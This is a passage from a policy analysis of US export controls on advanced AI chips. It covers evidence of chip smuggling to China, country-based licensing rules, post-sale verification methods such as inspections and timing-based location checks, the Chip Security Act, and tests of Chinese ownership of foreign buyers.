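C4ADS also looked for the buyers in Chinese procurement contracts dated from July 1, 2025, to January 15, 2026. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million renminbi ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 a chip. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists some of the purchases. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s through a subsidiary of the conglomerate Tsinghua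 Unigroup that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. In other purchases, the chips took up a few lines of large contracts covering many products and vendors.

These contracts are good evidence that restricted chips are on sale in China, but weaker evidence of recent smuggling, because they show when a university bought a chip, not when it entered the country. Some of the chips may come from lawful stocks, since Nvidia could sell A100s in China until the autumn of 2022 and A800s until November 2023. One of C4ADS's examples, a request by Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten gaming cards, was still an open tender. The count may also miss most smuggled chips, because it covers only six months of contracts and only the chips that the documents name.

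### Three ways to license by country

Licensing by country adds a government check on the first sale. The designs differ in how many countries they cover.

| Design | Lawful buyers who need a license | What BIS sees before shipment | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country requirement | None, unless another control applies | Usually nothing | The buyer deceives the seller, or the seller's staff take part |
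| License for named risk countries | Buyers in those countries | The buyer, quantity and stated use | Smugglers buy through a country that is not on the list |
| Worldwide license with tiers and quotas | Most buyers outside a group of allies, above a small-order limit | The same for most of the world, with a running total for each country | Front companies split orders; smugglers buy through the allies; lawful buyers and their governments object |

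Having no license requirement takes little work to administer and suits countries where nearly all buyers are honest, but it leaves sellers to check their buyers. Since November 2023, the United States has required licenses to export advanced AI chips to most countries in Country Groups D:1 and D:4. It tried to introduce a worldwide requirement in January 2025.

### Tiers and quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

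The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send advanced AI chips to any buyer in any country. BIS reasoned that some risk of diversion exists everywhere, even when the buyer is an approved company in an allied country with strong export controls. It also cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in various countries where no license was needed.

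Exceptions then removed much of the burden. Companies based in 18 allied countries, among them Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom, could receive chips there without an individual license or a quota. For China and the other arms-embargoed countries, BIS would go on refusing. Most of the world fell in between, and there the rule set two limits in TPP:

| Limit | TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
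|---|---|---|---|
| Quota for one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |

BIS would presume approval until a country's quota ran out and refuse further applications after that. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. Data center companies that met security standards could apply for a separate allowance of up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

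A quota limits how many chips can be diverted when every other check fails. The servers in the Supermicro case held about 141,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times what a middle-tier country's quota would have let it import over three years. A single pass-through company could not have bought that many without applying for validated status, which would have required showing BIS a real, secure data center.

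The small-order exception would have been easier to abuse. It spared universities and small firms the paperwork, and orders under it did not count toward the quota. Thirty companies, each buying 1,700 H100s in a year, could therefore have imported 51,000, more than the national quota for three years, without applying for a license. Each of the 50 shipments that C4ADS found held about one server and would have been far below the limit. Such an exception depends on sellers being able to tell when thirty buyers are really one. Regulators could count orders by ultimate owner, or count small orders toward the national quota, so that BIS would at least see the total.

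BIS never enforced the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was ending the rule. Industry and US partners and allies had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster. The department said the rule's requirements were burdensome for companies and that putting dozens of countries in a second tier harmed diplomatic relations. That tier included Switzerland, Israel, and NATO member Poland.

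*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raised a strategic objection as well, arguing that the rule could drive middle-tier countries toward Chinese-led chips and models. It pointed to Malaysia, which was on course to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026, and to India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all of which had built their AI plans on access to more computing power. Since the rule never took hold, nobody knows whether they would have switched. A quick switch was unlikely, because China had few advanced chips to spare for export in 2025. But the rule would have hurt lawful buyers whether or not their countries switched, because once a country reaches its quota, honest data centers are blocked as surely as smugglers.

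The long notice period may have given buyers time to stock up before quotas were due to take effect in May 2025. Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of that year, nearly as much as in all of 2024, and almost $2 billion of that left in March, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. Malaysia was building data centers quickly at the time, which could also explain the surge.

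### The five-country requirement

In November 2026 BIS went back to naming countries. It kept the requirement for groups D:1 and D:4 and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS made the rule public on November 16 and it took effect on November 19, which left almost no time to stockpile. Goods already in transit got a 30-day grace period under certain conditions.

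Companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, don't need this license if the exporter reports the transaction to BIS. A Microsoft data center in Malaysia can therefore keep receiving chips, while a Malaysian, Japanese or French company there has to wait for a license. The reporting requirement covers reexports and transfers within a country as well as first exports. If the American company sells its servers to a local firm, that sale needs a license.

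The exclusion keeps the largest cloud companies out of the licensing queue and lets BIS concentrate on buyers it knows less about. The separate control on data centers that serve Chinese customers still applies to American companies abroad, so they can't rent out chips freely. The exclusion is a weaker safeguard against diversion, because an American address is poor evidence that a buyer is honest. Supermicro is an American company. In the autumn of 2026 prosecutors also charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, as Constantin notes, and SemiAnalysis believes that reexports from the United States are the largest source of smuggled chips. BIS can stop a suspicious series of orders partway through if it compares each buyer's reported total with the data centers that buyer is known to run. If it only files the reports, they will help prosecutors after the chips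 have been diverted.

A license mainly adds a chance to make the same comparison. A buyer can falsely claim in a letter that it will install $2.5 billion of servers, but it will find it harder to produce a building with the 100-megawatt grid connection that Grunewald estimates they need. A licensing officer can ask for the buyer's contract with the power company before the first server leaves. An officer who relied on the letter alone would have approved the same sales that Supermicro's compliance team did.

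### Are these the right countries?

BIS says the five countries present a higher risk, but its summary of the rule gives no figures for any of them. Public evidence supports the choice of some of these countries better than others.

| Country | Published evidence of diversion | License needed after November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Shipments in Kondi's data; a $3.2 billion mismatch in server trade with China | Yes |
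| Singapore | A fraud case over servers sent to Malaysia; the home of Megaspeed | Yes |
| Indonesia | Imports at prices typical of AI servers, found by SemiAnalysis | Yes |
| Thailand, Brazil | None in Kondi's data | Yes |
| Vietnam | Shipments in Kondi's data; the company that C4ADS traced earlier | Yes, as a member of group D:1 |
| India | Shipments in Kondi's data | No |
| Taiwan | Transit point in the Supermicro case | No |

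BIS may have intelligence on Thailand and Brazil that it can't publish. India's omission is harder to explain. Of the three transit countries in Kondi's data, India is now the only one where an ordinary buyer needs no license. The amounts found there were small, and Washington has diplomatic reasons to spare India. But the omission gives smugglers who already have partners in India a reason to use them more.

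A license requirement may not stop small shipments through third countries. Sales to Vietnam have needed a license since November 2023, but Kondi found shipments passing through the country between 2023 and 2025. Some may have preceded the requirement, but others suggest that people willing to break the rule on shipping to China will also break the one on shipping to Vietnam, at least for a server or two at a time.

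Analysts expect smuggling to move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. All three have large data center industries in which another big order attracts little attention, and none needs a license for a buyer without Chinese ownership. Their customs services and courts are also strong, and a broker would have to set up new companies, bank accounts and freight contacts there. Some smuggling will move and some will stop, and the effect of the rule depends on the proportion:

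Reduction in smuggling = share that used the five countries × share of that which the license blocks × (1 − share of the blocked trade that moves elsewhere)

Suppose 60% of smuggled chips went through the five countries and the license blocks 70% of those. Smuggling falls by 42% if none of the blocked trade finds another route, by 21% if half does, and by only about 4% if nine-tenths does. Nobody has measured any of these inputs, but the share that finds another route matters most and will be the first to show in trade statistics. Analysts can watch for a jump in servers priced at $350,000 or more going to countries that imported few of them before.

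The AI Diffusion Rule would not have solved this problem either. Japan, Taiwan and most of Western Europe were among its 18 favored allies, so a front company that passed for a local business could have bought chips there without a license. Extending the license requirement to allies would close that route but provoke the same protests that ended the earlier rule. A less contentious step is to keep sales to allies license-free but require exporters to report large ones, as they already must for American companies in the five countries. BIS could then track the trade before deciding whether to require licenses for it.

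### Permit rules in the transit countries

US officers have no power to open a box in a foreign port. Local customs officers do, but they have no grounds to hold a shipment if its papers are accurate and no local law forbids it. Transit countries can give them those grounds by passing their own laws.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone exporting, transshipping or moving high-performance American AI chips through the country to get a permit under its Strategic Trade Act and notify the government at least 30 days ahead. The permit applies where US licensing can't reach, when chips leave Malaysia for China. Malaysian officers do find some shipments, and in October 2026 they intercepted AI servers that had been falsely declared. But enforcement depends on officers recognizing AI servers among many ordinary ones, and on the government being willing to keep looking even though Malaysia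 trades heavily with China.

MSPoweruser's *Chinese AI Firms Fly Hard Drives, Tap Foreign Nvidia Servers* mentions that Singapore's authorities investigated people who misrepresented shipments of Nvidia servers. In February 2025, Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they deceived the suppliers about who would use the servers. Fraud charges let Singapore act without enforcing another country's export rules, but they require a lie to the supplier, so they would not fit a case in which the supplier's own staff knew about the scheme.

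Taiwan maintains a list of foreign organizations that need a permit to receive its strategic high-tech goods, and it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in June 2025. Like the US Entity List, the list stops sales to the organizations on it but does little to prevent a front company in a third country from buying on their behalf.

### Adding and removing countries

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It threatens those governments with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower standing under US export rules, and the people involved with listing or a temporary ban on receiving US goods. The rule's summary doesn't specify how much diversion counts as "higher than normal"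 or how a country gets off the list.

Quick, discretionary additions make sense, because smugglers could use a formula to work out how much they could send through each country before BIS reacted. BIS could still use a number internally to decide where to look, such as the difference between how many servers a country imports and how many its data centers can power. At 14.3 kilowatts each, 10,000 eight-chip B200 servers need 143 megawatts before cooling. If a country imports that many in a year and opens only 50 megawatts of suitable data centers, about 6,500 servers have no obvious place to run. Some will be in warehouses waiting for construction to finish, so the gap would be a reason to inspect but not proof of smuggling. A mismatch in trade records like the one Epoch AI found for Malaysia would strengthen the case.

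The terms for taking a country off the list need to be clearer than the terms for adding one. Malaysia tightened its law in 2025 and went on the list in 2026 anyway, so other governments may conclude that passing a permit law won't help them. BIS could offer to drop the license requirement for a country that licenses onward shipments itself, lets American officers inspect data centers, and shows for a year or two that its imports match its installed servers. It would be a mistake to remove a country only because there has been little sign of smuggling for a while, since the license requirement may be the reason.

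## Checking where chips are after they are sold

A licensing officer reviews a sale once, before the chips leave, but the chips run for years and their owner can resell or move them at any time. Some buyers get their chips from Nvidia or a server builder, and others from small resellers supplied by a few large distributors. Avellar and Grunewald note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for what a reseller does next unless they had knowledge of it. The reseller is liable, but to prove a violation, US officials would need access to records, and perhaps a building, in another country.

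Even a careful license review therefore leaves BIS with little more than the buyer's promise. Several kinds of later check can test that promise.

| Method | What it shows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building on one day | The operator stages the site |
| Video inspection | The same, without the travel | The operator sends a fake or prerecorded feed |
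| Random return request | That a particular chip can reach a US office within a day or two | Someone puts the serial number on another chip |
| Registry | Where each chip is supposed to be | Owners file false entries or none |
| Operator reporting | What the operator claims to have | The operator lies or doesn't know |
| Location verification | The greatest possible distance between a running chip and a known server | The chip is off or doesn't answer |

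### Inspections and returned chips

Before an inspection, the operator sends in its license, a map of its racks and a list of serial numbers. Inspectors read the numbers on a sample of machines and compare them with the list. BIS's records are a weak basis for these checks because they show how many chips a company has received over time, and the EAR's record-keeping rules don't require a log of what is on site. The exceptions are data center companies that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users", which must keep such logs and report twice a year.

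The Supermicro case illustrates how people may try to deceive inspectors. According to the indictment, dummy servers carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. A better test than checking labels is to switch a machine on and have its chip prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it, which a dummy can't do.

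Video inspections cost less, but Avellar and Grunewald rate them as less effective because an operator could fake the video with AI. An auditor can make that harder by directing an employee through the building live and making requests that nobody could have prepared for, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack.

BIS could also run a random return program, picking serial numbers and giving the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Data centers already replace faulty chips, about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, so removing a few more would be a small burden. But a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes only a few hours, so meeting the deadline wouldn't by itself prove that a chip had been in Malaysia. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring owners to use an established courier such as FedEx, which would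 make it harder to ship chips from an unauthorized place.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't need to see every chip. Suppose a share *p* of a large shipment is missing and the inspector picks *n* chips at random from the shipping list. The chance that all *n* are present is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

Chance of noticing a loss = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all present is 0.95ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, 0.95ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. Since ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4, the inspector must check 59 chips.

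| Share missing | Chips to check for a 95% chance of noticing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 50% | 5 |

The number of chips an inspector must check hardly depends on the size of the shipment, unless the shipment is small. If 5% of the chips are missing, the inspector must check 45 chips out of 100, 57 out of 1,000, and 59 in a data center with 100,000.

The formula assumes that each chip goes missing independently, but smugglers move whole servers. If each server holds eight chips, an inspector can check 59 chips by opening only eight servers, but then has a 34% chance of noticing that 5% of the servers are gone. Checking one chip in each of 59 servers raises the chance back to 95%.

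In the Supermicro case, the prosecutors' figures imply that at least a fifth of the servers went to China. Checking fourteen servers at random would probably have revealed that some were missing, provided the inspectors could tell a real server from a dummy. The inspector must choose the sample from a list supplied by the manufacturer, because an operator would choose machines it still has.

One missing chip isn't proof of smuggling, because operators also replace chips for ordinary reasons. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, there is a 23% chance that the operator has replaced at least one of the 59 chips within a year, so inspectors need a record of those replacements.

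### Registries and operator reports

A chip registry lists each chip's serial number, owner and location. Inspectors could sample from it, and it would reveal when two owners claim the same serial number. Starting a registry is fairly easy because few factories make advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a technical assessment, counts fewer than two dozen that could make chips below 14 nanometers in 2023. Keeping the registry accurate is harder, since BIS would depend on foreign owners to report each resale and on foreign governments to require those reports.

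Reports from operators are the cheapest check. They work best with companies that run their own data centers and have much to lose from a false statement. But a company can unknowingly file a false report if the employees who know where the servers went deceive the ones who sign it. Registries and reports are therefore most useful when combined with a check that doesn't rely on the owner's word.

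### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification asks the chip itself. GPS is a poor way to do this because satellite signals often can't get through data center walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, instead recommends measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message:

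1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and keeps a matching public key that can check the chip's signatures.
2. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Because the number is new, nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and the signature shows which chip answered.
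4. The landmark stops the clock, checks the signature and works out how far away the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go both ways, so:

Maximum distance in kilometers = round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2 × 200

Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows for 100 kilometers of distance.

IAPS applied this method to a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka. Real network measurements between the two cities gave a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds, or 9.33 milliseconds for the round trip, so the chip can be at most 933 kilometers from Osaka. Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometers from Osaka, and a reply from there would take at least 13.6 milliseconds, so the chip can't be there.

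Suppose the owner then resells the chip to a company in Shanghai. The measured round-trip time grows to 48.48 milliseconds, and the maximum distance to 4,848 kilometers. A circle with that radius around Osaka contains both Shanghai and Tokyo, so the measurement no longer confirms that the chip is in Japan. This is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the chip is in China.

### What limits the precision

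A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one proves very little, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. In IAPS's data, a message between Seoul and Shanghai takes about as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far from Seoul. Repeating the test helps because congestion can only add time. An unsigned design note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven professors, recommends taking about 20 measurements in a row and using the shortest.

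The precision needed depends on how far a country is from China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is about 2,000 kilometers away, so if a chip reported to be in southern Malaysia responds to a landmark in Singapore within 20 milliseconds, it is not in China. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, so the limit for a landmark there is at most 1.5 milliseconds. The method works well for Malaysia and Singapore, but northern Vietnam and Taiwan would need landmarks very close to the data centers.

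Combining measurements from many landmarks gives an estimated position as well as a maximum distance. The design note cites experiments that located machines to within about 100 kilometers, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. These experiments show how accurately internet timing can locate machines in places with good networks, but not how well it would work in Southeast Asia or against an owner who is trying to cheat.

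### Ways to defeat the check

An owner can easily delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. Speeding up a reply is harder, though a smuggler could lease "dark fiber", unused cable with no other traffic on it. Light travels no faster in dark fiber, so the maximum distance still holds, but a system that estimates position from typical delays could place the chip closer than it is. Radio or laser links through air or space can be faster than fiber, since their signals travel at about 300 kilometers per millisecond.

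A regulator can rule out that trick by using the higher speed in the formula, but this causes more false alarms. The Tokyo chip's maximum distance becomes 1,400 kilometers, just enough to reach Shanghai, so an honest owner fails the check. IAPS expects that properly located chips would fail this stricter check perhaps more than half the time. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem for that chip.

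The keys are a more serious weakness. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. An ordinary computer in Malaysia could then respond in place of a chip in China and pass the timing check. Tee and Happel propose recognizing each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, and their method correctly identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the H100's protection against reinstalling older firmware is also probably not secure enough, so reliable checks might need new chips.

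The location check can also be fooled without any theft. According to the design note, most AI chips can't run the exchange with the landmark themselves and rely on a general-purpose processor beside them. If that processor can sign replies, it can stay in the approved data center and keep answering after the AI chip has left. To prevent this, the AI chip has to sign every timed challenge itself.

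### What a timed reply cannot show

The location check works only when a chip is running and connected to the internet. It can't locate a chip on a ship or in a warehouse, where smugglers often divert servers. A chip that never responds may be broken, in storage, kept offline for security, or smuggled into China. BIS would need a registry of the chips that should respond, and a deadline after which an owner has to explain why one hasn't.

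The check also cannot identify who is using the chip. A chip in Johor passes every time, even if a Chinese company is renting it over the internet. It would also pass after being resold to another Malaysian company that BIS had never approved. Location verification is a control on smuggling, and gaps such as remote access and resale within a country need other controls.

### Trials and Nvidia's own software

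Engineers have made a basic version work on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used servers from Google's cloud service as landmarks, so a network could start without new buildings. Neither Transformer nor Avellar and Grunewald give an error rate for it, which matters a great deal at scale. If landmarks checked a million chips a day and wrongly failed one in a thousand, investigators would get 1,000 false alarms daily. Flagging a chip only after it fails repeatedly over hours or days would reduce these, but not those caused by a lasting detour in network traffic.

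In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor chips across their data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), an account of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia's location technology measures delays in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs, and that it will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Installing the software is optional, and smugglers have no reason to do so, though an honest company might use it to find stolen servers.

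Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill that would mandate such checks, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm this. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own product make it hard to argue that the basic check is infeasible. It is fairer to say that the check is untested across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may be hostile.

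Technical assessments differ mainly on timing. Avellar and Grunewald think manufacturers could implement the method in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also rates its feasibility as high, but estimates two to four years and rates its precision as relatively low. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds software checks feasible in the near term but expects strong tamper resistance to need more research. The first and third assessments are not fully independent, because the third relies heavily on the 2024 IAPS study and Grunewald works at IAPS.

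### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version in March 2026. On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill, which includes language from the Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

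The bill's House sponsor had offered a full text for the defense bill in June. Under Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the steps would be as follows, though the December text may differ:

| Latest time after enactment | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to require |
| 270 days | Commerce proposes regulations |
| 1 year | Exported AI chips must have a "chip security mechanism" |
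| 2 years | Commerce assesses whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
| About 4 years | Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms |

The amendment no longer requires location verification. Commerce could accept periodic on-site audits, statements from US companies that keep continuous control of their chips, network timing, or another method it considers reliable. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. This flexibility makes sense because a Microsoft data center and an unknown reseller present different risks, but it also lets Commerce settle for weak checks. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. An operator that knows the date has time to prepare dummy servers, so Commerce should require short notice and random samples in its regulations.

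The amendment would also let Commerce record each exported chip's location and current user, and require exporters to report chips that fail a check. Commerce would have to consider loosening country rules for chips that carry a security mechanism. Honest buyers, such as a data center in Malaysia, might then accept regular checks in exchange for easier licensing.

The requirement would apply only to chips that leave the United States or move abroad. A smuggler who buys servers in California and exports them illegally would ignore it as they would any other export rule. The check would still help if manufacturers put the same software on every chip they sell, because smuggled chips would then stop responding or respond from too far away.

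### Objections and replies

Much of the opposition concerns control over the chip. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, a paper by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says in response that the Act explicitly forbids such features. The June amendment is weaker than an explicit ban. It doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches, hardware changes, or features that stop chips working outside a set area, but it leaves Commerce's other legal powers unchanged.

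The fear of a kill switch also has some basis in supporters' proposals. In 2025 Foster told Reuters he planned a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and the design note suggests slowing down or disabling chips that fail verification. But a timed reply requires none of these features. The landmark receives a signed number and cannot stop the chip. Manufacturers could make that easier to believe by publishing the code and letting customers' security teams test it.

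Critics also worry that any new connection gives hackers a way in. This risk is real, particularly for operators that keep their chips off the internet and would have to open a path through their firewalls. It is smaller if the chip accepts only a random number, returns only a signature, and gives the landmark no access to the customer's data. The amendment would require Commerce to examine whether stronger mechanisms introduce new vulnerabilities. Audits may be the better choice for the most sensitive sites.

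In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its China-market H20 chip. Transformer reports that US tracking proposals appear to have fueled their concerns, and that Nvidia denied its chips contained kill switches or backdoors. Opponents conclude that a mandate would drive foreign customers to Huawei, an argument similar to the one CSIS made about the AI Diffusion Rule, but Huawei's chips remain scarce and weaker than Nvidia's. China raised its questions when no tracking law existed, so dropping the Act might not remove the suspicion. The customers most likely to be put off are in third countries, and Commerce could win some of them over with the easier licensing that the amendment contemplates.

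The direct cost of checking locations is small. IAPS first estimated less than $1 million for several years of operation with a few dozen landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald now expect up to $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. Spread over a million chips, the high estimate for landmarks is $12.50 per chip per year. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated the government's cost at $12 million through 2031. None of these figures includes the time honest operators would spend explaining false alarms, which could be the larger expense.

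The hardest objection to answer concerns chips already sold. A firmware update could add the check to H100s, which already contain suitable keys, but their owners would have to install it. Commerce could require companies that want new chips to enroll their old ones. This would cover honest operators and expose some that can't account for past purchases. But it would do nothing about the smuggled chips already in China, whose owners would not install the update.

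## Buyers abroad that are owned or controlled from China

The first US chip controls, in October 2022, depended mainly on where a chip was going. A Chinese company could therefore have a subsidiary in Singapore buy chips and train models on them there, without smuggling anything.

Controls that name companies have a different gap, because a listing generally doesn't cover the company's subsidiaries. If the company forms a new affiliate, BIS has to list it separately. To close either gap, BIS has to define when a company abroad counts as Chinese.

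### Five tests of ownership and control

| Test | Question | What the seller must find out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Where is the buyer registered? | One entry in a company register | Every foreign subsidiary passes |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Where is the company at the top of the chain based? | Each majority owner, up to the top | The top company may be a shell, or belong to one person |
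| 50% ownership | Do restricted parties together own at least half? | The size of each restricted party's share | A 49% stake passes |
| Effective control | Who can decide what the buyer does, through votes, board seats, loans or contracts? | The buyer's private agreements | Two honest sellers can reach different answers |
| Beneficial ownership | Which people ultimately own the buyer? | The people behind every holding company and nominee | Someone must still decide which people, and how large a share, should count |

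An invented example shows how the tests differ. Alder, a company headquartered in Shenzhen, is on the Entity List and belongs entirely to its founder, who lives there. Alder owns 60% of Birch, a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Birch owns 55% of Cedar, a company registered in Japan, and Cedar orders B200s. An ordinary Japanese buyer needs no license, so only a test of ownership or control could stop the sale.

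The headquarters test covers Cedar because Alder is at the top of the chain. The result of the 50% test depends on how BIS counts ownership. If BIS multiplies the two stakes, Alder owns 60% × 55% = 33% of Cedar, which is below the threshold. If BIS applies the test one step at a time, Birch is restricted because Alder owns most of it, and Cedar is then restricted because Birch owns most of it.

Under its own 50% rule, the Affiliates Rule, BIS counted ownership one step at a time. According to JD Supra's *One-Year Suspension of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities*, the rule included shares held by unlisted companies that were themselves subject to license requirements. It also added separate owners' shares together, so Cedar would have been restricted if two listed companies had each owned 30% of it.

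Small changes to the ownership chain produce different results. The table assumes a beneficial ownership test that covers anyone living in China who holds at least 25%.

| Version of the chain | Incorporation | Headquarters | 50% owned by listed parties | Effective control | Beneficial ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Misses | Catches | Catches | Catches | Catches (33%) |
| Alder is not on the Entity List | Misses | Catches | Misses | Catches | Catches (33%) |
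| Birch owns 40% of Cedar and a Japanese investor owns 60%, but Alder lends Cedar the money for the chips and rents all of them | Misses | Misses | Misses | Probably catches | Misses (24%) |
| The founder owns all of Birch personally, and Alder owns none of it | Misses | Unclear | Misses, unless the founder is listed too | Catches | Catches (55%) |

The effective control test does best in the table but is the hardest for a seller to apply. A server company can look up a customer's shareholders, at least in countries with open registers, but it can't demand to see the customer's loan agreements. It makes more sense for sellers to apply the headquarters test and for BIS to judge control when it reviews a license or investigates a large buyer.

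A beneficial ownership test also has to avoid catching people merely because they are Chinese. If the test were based on nationality, a Chinese citizen who had run a business in Osaka for twenty years would need a license for every purchase. A test based on residence avoids most of this problem, but it misses an owner who lives in Osaka and acts for a company in Shenzhen.

### The headquarters test and the doubt about it

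BIS chose the headquarters test in October 2023, effective that November. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the test began as an end-user control covering both tiers of advanced AI chips. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for the stronger tier, 3A090.a, to another section of the EAR, where it became part of the rule's new worldwide license requirement. In May 2025 BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule's new requirements.

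Sellers then had to work out whether the older test had stopped applying along with the text around it. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that some Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere assumed it had and bought advanced chips. On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington.

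BIS published its guidance two days later, confirming that the headquarters test still applied everywhere outside the United States because the test predated the AI Diffusion Rule. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance covers servers and other products containing the chips.

BIS's argument is stronger. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the test only for the stronger chips. If the announcement had switched that part off, a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore would have needed a license for the weaker 3A090.b chips but not for a B200, which nobody can have intended. Still, BIS left the doubt unresolved for more than a year. Tech Times, citing a Bloomberg report, writes that administration officials disagreed about whether their policy had opened a gap.

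The doubt was also procedural. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the guidance came just after the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the administration hadn't completed the notifications to Congress that its non-enforcement policy required. This didn't affect the headquarters test, but it drew attention to how informally BIS had set aside a major rule.

Until further notice, the guidance lets "bona fide" data center operators keep using, storing and servicing chips that have already been delivered. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* interprets this as covering data centers that may have received chips without the necessary license. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS doesn't define a bona fide operator, and that the term could include several kinds of company. This leniency protects landlords and customers who had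 no part in the purchase, but it also lets a Chinese parent company keep benefiting from a cluster it should have needed a license to buy. BIS could have attached a condition, such as registering the chips so that it would at least know where they are.

BIS could have avoided the dispute by leaving the headquarters test in its own section, or by listing in May 2025 the requirements that remained in force. It has since relied on the test again, for customers who rent chips remotely, but the May guidance doesn't define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent". Without definitions, the headquarters of Birch, the top company in the last version of the invented chain, could be a mailbox in the Cayman Islands or the founder's office in Shenzhen. Crowell & Moring advises sellers to trace the beneficial owners as well, which is a sensible precaution while the terms are undefined.

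### The 50% Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule was meant to close the second gap, new affiliates of listed companies. BIS published it on September 30, 2025. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that BIS modeled it on the Treasury Department's long-standing 50% rule for financial sanctions. The Affiliates Rule covered companies at least half owned by parties on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, among others. Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* notes that it took effect immediately, which was hard on companies without a ready source of ownership data.

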